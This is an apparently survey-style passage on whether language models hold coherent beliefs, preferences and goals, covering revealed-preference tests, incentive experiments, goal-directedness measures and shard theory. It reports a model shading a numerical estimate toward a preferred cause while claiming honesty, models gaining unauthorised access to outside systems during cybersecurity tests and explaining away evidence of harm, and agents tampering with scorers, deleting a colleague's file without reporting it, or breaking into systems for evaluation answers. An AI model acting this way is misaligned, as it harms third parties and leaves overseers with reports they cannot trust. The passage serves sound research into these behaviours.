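In real tasks a model has to estimate the probabilities itself, and the estimate it reports may have little to do with what it does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked for a decision, so that neither answer could influence the other.

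If the reported probability contains everything the model's decision takes into account about the disease, then the truth should not help predict the decision once the probability is known. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill. It diagnoses the disease in 20 of them:

| | Diagnosed, out of 30 ill | Diagnosed, out of 70 healthy |
|---|---|---|
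| Passes | 6 (20%) | 14 (20%) |
| Fails | 15 (50%) | 5 (7%) |

In the second row, the model separates ill patients from healthy ones far better than it could using only a 30% chance of illness for each patient. Its decisions must therefore use information that the reported probability leaves out.

The test does not assume any particular utility function, or even strict maximisation. It covers any chooser that picks probabilities for its actions so as to maximise:

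expected utility − a penalty that depends on those probabilities

The softmax rule, random utility models and the policy that balances reward against distance from a reference model all fit this description. The utilities may depend on the decision and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the patient's other details. Without that restriction, for any set of decisions there would be some utility function that fits, for the same reason that Shah's construction fits any behaviour.

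Passing this test is weak evidence, because a model that picked both its probabilities and its decisions at random would pass. Yamin and colleagues therefore also check that, as the reported probability of illness rises, the model shifts towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill. Even a model that passes both tests might not be reporting a real belief.

The first version of the study tried to predict each decision from the reported probability, then measured how much the prediction improved when it also used the truth:

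| Model | Heart disease | Crying infants | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 22.8% | −2.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0% | 0.6% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

More reasoning brought GPT-5's decisions closer to its reported probabilities in all four tasks. With high reasoning, it also did not significantly violate the direction test. But all 16 combinations failed a formal test of independence, so none of the models' reports was a complete account.

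The latest version reverses the prediction. It uses the reported probability to estimate whether the patient is ill, then checks whether adding the model's decision improves the estimate. The underlying condition is the same, but the two versions' percentages are not comparable. Yamin and colleagues still find that reported beliefs leave out information, but they now describe the discrepancy as relatively small for the strongest models.

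A model can pass this sort of test and still have inconsistent probabilities. Its overall estimate for a patient should equal the average of its estimates for each possible value of some unknown fact, weighted by how likely it thinks each value is. In the first version, the models' errors on this check were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical program, and the models with the most consistent decisions did not reliably have smaller errors.

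In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models for 16 outputs about each case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. The cases came from kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and predictions of social-science experiments. For the most capable models, one inferred number per case, treated as a degree of belief, predicted the outputs well. In the best models, the probability given in response to a single request had more than 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions much less well.

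### Training a model to be coherent

In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using tests of this kind to train models as well as evaluate them. A training program would generate choice problems, collect the model's answers and penalise them according to how far they depart from the axioms. Nobody would need to supply correct answers, because the model's responses would be checked only against each other.

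One penalty measures how inconsistent a model's probabilities are. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. A bettor who relied on those probabilities would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents if it rains, and 25 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents if it doesn't. The bettor would spend 55 cents and get back 50, whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest guaranteed loss per dollar of the tickets' combined face value, here 0.05. It is zero exactly when the model's answers are consistent with the rules of probability.

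Another penalty applies to purchases. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples at $1 and bananas at $2, and buys two apples and four bananas. When the prices are swapped, it buys four apples and two bananas. Each time, the basket it didn't choose would have cost only $8, so the two choices contradict each other if more fruit is better. The contradiction disappears if a basket counts as rejected only when it cost less than 80% of the budget, so the penalty is 0.2. A third penalty applies to investments that pay different amounts in different circumstances, and depends on whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can explain all the choices.

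Andrews bases the penalties on representation theorems for finite sets of choices, because no tester could collect the complete ranking of acts that Savage's theorem requires. A model with no penalty has passed every test of that standard of rationality that can be run on its answers, but it might still fail on new questions.

Such consistency may not be hard to achieve in simple cases. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 out of 1 on the purchase measure, higher than people in comparable experiments, but the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Another study found that giving a model a role, such as biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its consistency.

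Andrews stresses that coherence does not determine what a model aims for. A shopping assistant that spent every budget on nothing but cigarettes would have a penalty of zero, because its purchases fit a utility function that counts cigarettes. Training on these penalties would therefore have to be combined with training that teaches the model what to aim for. The axioms would also need to be chosen carefully, since the strictest version would penalise ambiguity aversion, which may be sensible in a system that faces real uncertainty. Even if the training worked, it would guarantee only an as-if maximiser, because the penalties apply to the model's answers.

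### A preference or a skill in arithmetic?

A reasoning model that picks the option with the higher average payoff may just be solving a problem whose answer it has learned to recognise. An accountant can likewise work out which of two lottery tickets pays more on average without wanting either. The effect of training in mathematics and the importance of writing out the working both fit this explanation.

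Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B whether it preferred $20 or $30. It wrote that as an AI it has no personal preferences and cannot receive money, considered answering "Indifferent", noted that the expected answer to such questions is sometimes the larger sum, and chose $30. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produces an answer, but this text is about what the tester wants. Prompts can also easily change a model's attitude to risk. When the researchers told Qwen3 4B to act mildly afraid, it never gambled, however good the odds.

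Smolin and Wilder told models when to act in three equivalent ways: a probability threshold, the penalties for two kinds of error, or the terms of a bet. For example, if the penalty for a missed case is twice that for a false alarm, the model should act when the probability exceeds 1/3. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds they report, followed the instructions closely in all three forms, while weaker models' thresholds shifted with the wording. GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions therefore fit a utility function, but the prompt supplies that function, and a different prompt can replace it.

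*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that when models decided whether to take on paid contracts, their decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of how likely they were to succeed. The models had to estimate these probabilities themselves, so the task took more than arithmetic on given numbers. But the analysis assumed that more profit is better, and a model could accept that aim as part of the task.

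Evidence of a model's own preferences has to come from prompts that don't specify how much each outcome matters. The standard diagnosis prompts in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) are closer to this, because they don't state a scoring rule. The paper uses a model's decisions and reported probabilities to estimate how much weight it gives each kind of error. For example, a model that diagnoses a disease whenever it puts the probability above 20% is treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. If that ratio stayed near four across different wordings and roles, it would probably reflect the model's own preference. If it changed whenever the prompt hinted at a different attitude to risk, the better explanation would be that the model was following instructions.

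## Whether a model's stated preferences steer its work

A language model could rank outcomes consistently without acting on that ranking, just as a person can rank charities in the same order in every poll and never donate to any of them. The ranking describes how the model answers when asked to compare outcomes. It also carries over to some other questions, since the largest models in Mazeika and colleagues' tests named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open questions. But deployed models mostly write code, reports and translations, where nobody asks them to compare outcomes.

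If a utility function guided this work, it would affect how hard the model tried. Suppose effort e gives a chance p(e) of success and has a cost c(e), and success leads to an outcome worth u more than failure. A maximiser picks the level of effort with the highest:

p(e) × u − c(e)

If extra effort raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% but reduces utility by 0.1, a utility maximiser makes the effort only when success has a utility greater than 1. It would make the effort for an outcome with a utility of 2 but not for one with a utility of 0.5.

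To test whether a model's stated preferences motivate it, researchers have to measure how it ranks outcomes in one set of conversations, promise it some of those outcomes for succeeding at tasks in another set, and check whether its work improves. They also have to show that the work could have improved and that the judge would have recognised the improvement. Otherwise, a lack of improvement could mean that the promised outcomes didn't motivate the model, that it was already doing its best, or that the judge couldn't recognise better work.

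### A writing competition with different prizes

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a test of this kind on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5:

1. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities by Mazeika and colleagues' method. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved among different religions, nationalities and animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.
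2. They gave the model a writing task: a persuasive essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas.
3. The model wrote one text with a promised outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another with one from the bottom third. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.
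4. Three other models compared the two texts without seeing the promises. They judged each pair in both orders, and the majority decided.

More than half of the judges' 8,400 pairwise comparisons ended in ties. In the rest, the text written for the liked outcome won 51.2% of the time on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger gaps in utility did not reliably improve the writing, and a promise to save 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

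### What the controls rule out

Zhou and Ackerman made several other comparisons with the same tasks and judges:

| First text | Second text | First text wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked outcome | Disliked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for effort | No request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

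The request for effort told the model that the task was extremely important and that it should take the greatest possible care. It improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the tasks left room for improvement and the judges could recognise it. The request also made reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, while a liked outcome made them less than two words longer.

In the same competition prompt, the prize could also be a harmful outcome, such as research on bioweapons that target ethnic groups. Some models refused to write for these prizes. When models did write, the quality of their texts fell, so they were not simply ignoring the prize.

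Another objection is that a model may lose nothing by trying harder. A maximiser would then do its best for any outcome better than failure, even saving a single cockroach, and would write equally good texts for liked and disliked outcomes. But the prompts in the effort test already included a promise to fund healthcare at a children's hospital, and the request still improved the writing, so the models had not been doing their best for an obviously good cause. Texts written for liked outcomes were no better than those written for the hospital without the request, winning 48.6% of comparisons.

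The experiment can't exclude a small effect, but the top of the interval is only 3.6 points above chance, compared with an average effect of 26.8 points for asking for effort. Dislike may also matter more than liking. In the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the liked outcome won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's online account of the project, attributes this entirely to the political policies, where the models seem to have written worse for policies they disliked rather than better for those they liked. The harmful outcomes had a similar effect, but Zhou and Ackerman chose them because developers had probably trained the models to avoid such things. A model could learn to do poor work in harmful contexts without weighing outcomes in general.

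### Advice and refusals follow the ranking

A ranking may still influence other kinds of behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed leading models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. They asked each model to compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs, then looked for signs of the resulting ranking in separate conversations.

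The models' advice closely matched their own rankings of recipients. When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the correlation between a model's recommendations and its ranking was between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved recipients they ranked low.

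However, the match between models' stated preferences and their advice is weak evidence of motivation, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are very similar questions. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences. The refusals are more interesting because nobody had asked the models to treat recipients differently.

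Slama and colleagues tested performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They told the models that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they ranked higher, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The effects were tiny. One of the two models with a positive effect was 88.9% accurate for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% accurate for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427.

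The models also worked as agents on 53 research tasks and 16 hacking challenges, for the benefit of their five most or five least preferred recipients. Slama and colleagues found no significant differences, but note that their samples were too small to detect a slight effect. BoolQ and the agent tasks may also be poor tests of effort, because models may already do as well as they can on them. Ackerman reports that strong encouragement didn't raise models' scores on three standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, apparently for this reason.

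Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training models to be helpful may override their preferences, which could then reappear where that training is weaker. Or the rankings may reflect associations learned from text, which are enough to produce consistent answers but not to guide their work.

### Generosity that depends on the wording

Economists have studied stated choices and behaviour with games in which one player divides money. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models the dictator game, in which the model decides what share of a pot to offer another player. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so a purely selfish player offers nothing. Most of the models often offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot.

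Cook and colleagues fitted a utility function that includes a dislike of inequality:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the player keeps. The α term penalises keeping more than half, and the β term penalises giving away more than half. If α is 0.42, the paper's figure for people, keeping everything is worth 0.58 and an even split 0.50, so the player keeps everything. If α is 1.5, keeping everything is worth −0.5, so an even split is better. The fitted α was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. The tenth model, Gemma 3, always offered nothing, so its α could not be estimated.

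The function describes each model's choices fairly well, but the choices change with the wording. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 44% of the pot when the prompt described the game in the third person and asked it to play Player A. It offered about 16% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player, and recommended offering about 1% when asked to advise Player A. The advice might reasonably differ because an adviser may consider only the client's interests, but the first two prompts describe the same decision.

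Presenting the game as a currency exchange also made the models more selfish. So did control vectors, sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards a concept. Telling the model to play a fictional person had less effect. In a simulated job search, where the model had to accept a wage offer or wait for another, some models' choices suggested inconsistent preferences. One utility function can describe all these choices only if the wording of a problem counts as part of its outcome.

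The models' explanations suggest that they were partly recalling research. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%, although a refusal in this game would have cost it nothing. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found more direct evidence of a gap between models' answers and their play. It used preferences fitted to the models' answers to predict the last round of several games, where players have no later rounds to plan for. The predictions differed from the actual results, most consistently in how much money the model won for itself.

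### Do the models believe the promise?

One reader of Ackerman's post objected that a model can probably tell the competition is fake, so even a motivated model would have no reason to try harder when no pandas will be saved. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes changed the writing in the same prompts, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning and much more often took the promise seriously.

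The model's written reasoning is better evidence of belief, because a model trained to avoid harmful subjects might write worse whenever a prompt mentions bioweapons, whether or not it believes that its essay will pay for them. But written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, so the model may still not believe the promise. A stronger test would vary how believable the promise is, or state different chances that the sponsor will pay, because a maximiser's effort should depend on the probability of the payment as well as its value.

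### Picking tasks and leaving them

Another way around disbelief is to let the model choose its own work. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and told them to pick one and do it. The consequence of choosing a task was doing it in the same response.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, even when the tedious and creative tasks would have produced equally long responses. This difference was larger in more capable models.

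In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted effect implies that, given one such question and one where honesty posed little risk of displeasing the user, a model would choose the first only about 14% of the time, other things being equal. Nearly all the models most preferred "leisure" questions, which Wang and colleagues had built by letting models write freely and then composing questions to elicit similar text.

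These choices affect what the model does next, while answers to a questionnaire may not. They still don't establish that the model compares how much it values each task. A model may favour the leisure questions because they lead to the kind of text it is most likely to write. Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't easily explain the dislike of tedium, since developers reward models for doing dull work. But people often complain about such work, and a model could have picked up the habit from their writing. Wang and colleagues could not test for this because they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training.

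In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, the models tended to pick the tasks they had rated higher, and the correlation between ratings and the quality of the work was 0.33. Ackerman points out that such a rating may be a prediction of how well the model will do, which could produce this correlation without any motivation. Nahum and colleagues also found that offering $1,000 for a task in the prompt made models more likely to choose it but did not consistently improve their work, whereas calling a task meaningless made the work worse.

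A choice between two tasks can't show whether a model would rather do neither. *Social Priors* (2026) adds the option of declining and sets its utility at zero, so a negative utility means the model would rather decline the task. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), models read letters in a simulated environment, and one model sometimes gave up the more productive option, often after reading challenging or critical letters. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two deployed models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a rare subset of conversations. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) presents evidence that models have preferences about when to leave a conversation.

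A model's preferences can depend on the character it is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to predict two open models' task preferences from their activations. The probe normally scored harmful tasks below harmless ones, but the order reversed when the model played an evil character.

### Trying again for a preferred recipient

The clearest evidence against Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion comes from a test of persistence. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error. They counted how many times each model tried before giving up, and separately asked how much it would like a donation to go to that recipient. The correlation between the number of attempts and the stated preference was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50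 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are imprecise because there were fewer than 20 recipients, but all three are positive.

Betley and colleagues also found that preferences can affect answers that should be neutral. They told models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's picks correlated at about 0.8 with how much it had said it liked each activity. The correlation almost disappeared when the model could use a coin-flipping tool.

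In another test, a user asked for an estimate of the total number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one attempt, where an estimate under 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million, kept revising the figure while insisting that it was being honest, and settled on 36 million.

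In these tests, a model can favour the outcome it prefers with a single decision, such as trying once more, naming one activity or lowering a number. Writing a better essay requires many small improvements, none of which obviously brings the prize closer. The models differ too, because Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced ones to save money. Running their competition with Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 would help show whether the kind of task or the choice of models explains the difference.

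## Whether AI agents hold to one goal over long tasks

Repairing a large program can take an agent hundreds of different actions. These give an observer much more evidence about whether the agent is pursuing a single goal than retrying a failed donation does, because each retry repeats the same small choice. Weighing that evidence requires a measure of goal-directedness that does not depend on the observer's impressions.

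### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may credit a system with goals when doing so helps to predict it. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function that the system might be maximising.
2. Build a range of noisy maximisers of that function, covering every level of success from always picking the best option, through choosing at random, to always picking the worst. For a single decision, each of them follows the softmax rule at a different temperature, which is negative for those that do worse than chance.
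3. Find the noisy maximiser that best predicts what the system does.
4. Measure how much better it predicts than uniform guessing, which gives every option the same probability.

For one decision, the score is the highest value that any of the noisy maximisers achieves for:

average of log P(action | noisy maximiser) − log(1 / number of options)

When a system makes several decisions, the method adds their scores together. It is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness because each noisy maximiser is as random as possible for the expected utility it achieves. The method therefore assumes nothing about the system except how well it does.

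In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best predictor also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Uniform guessing gets log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away would score the same, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. Multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, since adjusting the temperature compensates.

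An agent scores lower for succeeding at an easy task than at a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues placed an agent on a grid with a cliff and widened the area that counted as its goal. This lowered a perfect agent's score for reaching the goal, because more of the possible policies would also have reached it.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score for some function, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. The measure also can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour. On levels where the coin was always at the far end, the CoinRun agent would have scored equally well for seeking coins and for running to the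 right.

One of their theorems is useful for long tasks. If a courier's choices on Monday can affect Friday's delivery only through where the parcel is on Thursday night, the courier must appear at least as goal-directed towards that location as towards the delivery. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal before the task is finished, but can't tell from Thursday's evidence alone whether the courier wanted the parcel there for its own sake or in order to deliver it on Friday.

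### Whether models use their full abilities

A mouse that often misses the cheese may not want it, or may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate skill from aim by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

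Researchers asked models to build towers from simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to choose the two blocks that would make the tallest tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers first asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always used the two blocks that seemed tallest. The model's score was its improvement over random pairs divided by the simulated builder's improvement. For example, if random pairs averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers 17 cm and the model's towers 16.5 cm, the model would score 1.5/2, or 0.75.

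Eight models were tested in spring 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness when the task required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring the height was only a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, then built a poor tower without taking them. A single reading of a 10 cm block had a typical error of 1 cm, which averaging four readings would have halved.

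The greater length of the larger tasks did not explain the drop. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

These models were evidently not maximising the height of the tower alone, but they may have been maximising something broader. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may train models to keep their output short and finish promptly, and a model trained this way could reasonably stop after one reading. That explanation would still have to account for why the models took extra readings when measuring the height was the whole task but not when a tower depended on it. The results also cover only older models without built-in reasoning. Everitt and colleagues tried reasoning models too, but these often made up the results of their own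 actions.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that misses its assigned goal may be pursuing a different goal, or no goal at all. In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent systems behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. In a small survey, one group of scientists ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behaviour. Within each category, the more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that people may mistake a sensible action for an incoherent one when they don't understand it.

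Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the same pattern in language models' errors. They gave each model every question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

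Suppose an agent repairs the same program many times and passes a certain test in 60% of its runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 0.40. The squared bias is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The error-incoherence is therefore 0.24/0.40, or 0.6.

Two agents can fail equally often across a set of tests and still get very different error-incoherence scores. The score is 0 for an agent that always passes the same eight tests out of ten and always fails the other two, but 0.8 for an agent that passes each of the ten tests in 80% of its runs.

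Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on tasks that included multiple-choice exams in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would resist being switched off. In every setting, the models' errors were less consistent on tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Model size had mixed effects. On easy exam questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers infer that networks learn the right target sooner than they learn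 to pursue it reliably. Critics replied that the smallest networks missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else.

### What the error measure leaves out

The critics mainly object that error-incoherence measures a share of the error, not its amount. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so an agent that passes 99.9% of the time scores 0.999 and one that never passes scores 0. A program that prints the same wrong answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent, although it pursues no goal. Hägele and colleagues originally called their measure "incoherence" and adopted the narrower name after this criticism.

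Consistent errors need not come from a goal either. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is misinformed. Conversely, a player with a clear goal can produce inconsistent results. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, so a perfect player's losses would count as incoherent. The mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.8, yet assuming it wants cheese predicts its behaviour better than guessing.

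Question difficulty may confound the finding about long reasoning, because models reason longer on harder questions and may answer those questions less consistently for reasons unrelated to length. To partly address this, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent.

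This comparison controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but doesn't establish that long reasoning causes inconsistency. For some questions, a long argument may be able to make several answers plausible when a short argument can do so for only one. A model that is already unsure may also reason for longer. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a sign of difficulty than a cause of inconsistent errors.

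Averaging several answers also makes errors more consistent, because it reduces variance without changing bias. If the squared bias is 0.16 and the variance is 0.24, averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 0.06 and the error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.27. An agent working on real systems often can't average its actions this way, because it can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues take their results as some evidence that future AI systems may tend to fail unpredictably, as in an industrial accident, rather than by steadily pursuing goals that nobody trained for. However, they expect consistent errors to dominate where there is a serious mismatch between what training rewards and what developers want, and they believe their own tasks involved no such mismatch. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about agents that have learned to exploit a grader.

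### Reckless pursuit of an assigned task

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Individual runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, much longer than the tasks in most studies of goal-directedness.

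The models never left the exercise for another project, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 looked for another approach when one failed, whereas X's feed ranker makes no second attempt to get a like. Claude's persistence fits maximising a goal fairly well, and the goal came from the prompt. But the model pursued the task as written with too little regard for harm to outsiders, and the people who set the exercise certainly did not want that.

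Anthropic also restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Claude Mythos 5 more willing to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An expected-utility maximiser could behave like this if it gave the harm so little weight that avoiding it outweighed finishing the task only when the harm was nearly certain.

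Claude Mythos 5's beliefs fit expected utility theory less well. The theory keeps probabilities separate from utilities, so wanting to finish a task should not make the task seem more likely to be harmless. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concludes that the model tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing.

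An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but when Anthropic restarted it, it continued in most of the new runs. A fixed ranking of outcomes can't explain both responses to the same situation unless the model's choices or its reading of the evidence are also quite noisy.

### Cheating and whose goal it serves

Agents sometimes cheat on much more ordinary work. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one case, an agent that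 had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Deleting the file serves the user's stated goal of freeing space, but not the user's unstated wish to leave colleagues' work alone. Tampering with a scorer serves a goal the user never set, a high score, which reward hacking during training may have encouraged. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into another company's systems to look for the answers to an evaluation. That behaviour also fits the goal of a high score better than the testers' goal of measuring the agents' skill.

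An average rate doesn't measure how consistently a model pursues either kind of goal. A model could reach 62.8% by cheating every time in most scenarios and never in the rest, as a strict maximiser with fixed beliefs would. It could also reach that rate by cheating in about five runs out of eight in every scenario, which would suggest a noisy policy. Gray Swan ran each variant of its scenarios five times, so comparing the repeats could help to distinguish these patterns.

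The UK AI Security Institute defines cheating as taking any prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve a task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of the institute's cybersecurity test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. A model that chose actions only to complete the task would cheat whenever it predicted that cheating would help. The low rates therefore suggest that something other than the task's goal usually kept these models from cheating, unless they rarely found a useful way to cheat.

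## Accounts based on learned habits and learned characters

A model that cheats in only some of its test runs may not be ranking its actions by any single goal. Shard theory attributes such behaviour to learned habits, each of which affects the choice only in certain situations. Another line of work attributes it to the character the language model is playing.

### How habits become shards

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how people come to value things. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and particular situations activate. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward centre, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit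 the friend or tell a joke. *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells Pope and Turner's story of a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab a juice pouch, then to move around looking for one, and then to keep track of where one might be.

The theory extends to machines because developers train many of them by reinforcement too. It builds on Turner's argument that reward strengthens computations without necessarily becoming the system's goal. Suppose developers train an agent to look after shared storage:

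1. In early tasks, the agent deletes the largest file on a full disk and earns a reward. The update strengthens whatever led to the deletion, such as noticing the full disk and looking for large files.
2. In later tasks, some files carry a colleague's name. Deleting one of these earns a penalty and asking first earns a reward, so the update strengthens a habit of asking that the name sets off.
3. After training, each habit adds to or subtracts from the scores of the possible actions whenever its trigger appears.

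Shard theory has no agreed formula for the third step. In the simplest version, the contributions add up:

| Habit | Trigger | Delete | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free up space | Full disk | +3 | +1 |
| Protect colleagues' files | Name on the file | −4 | +1 |

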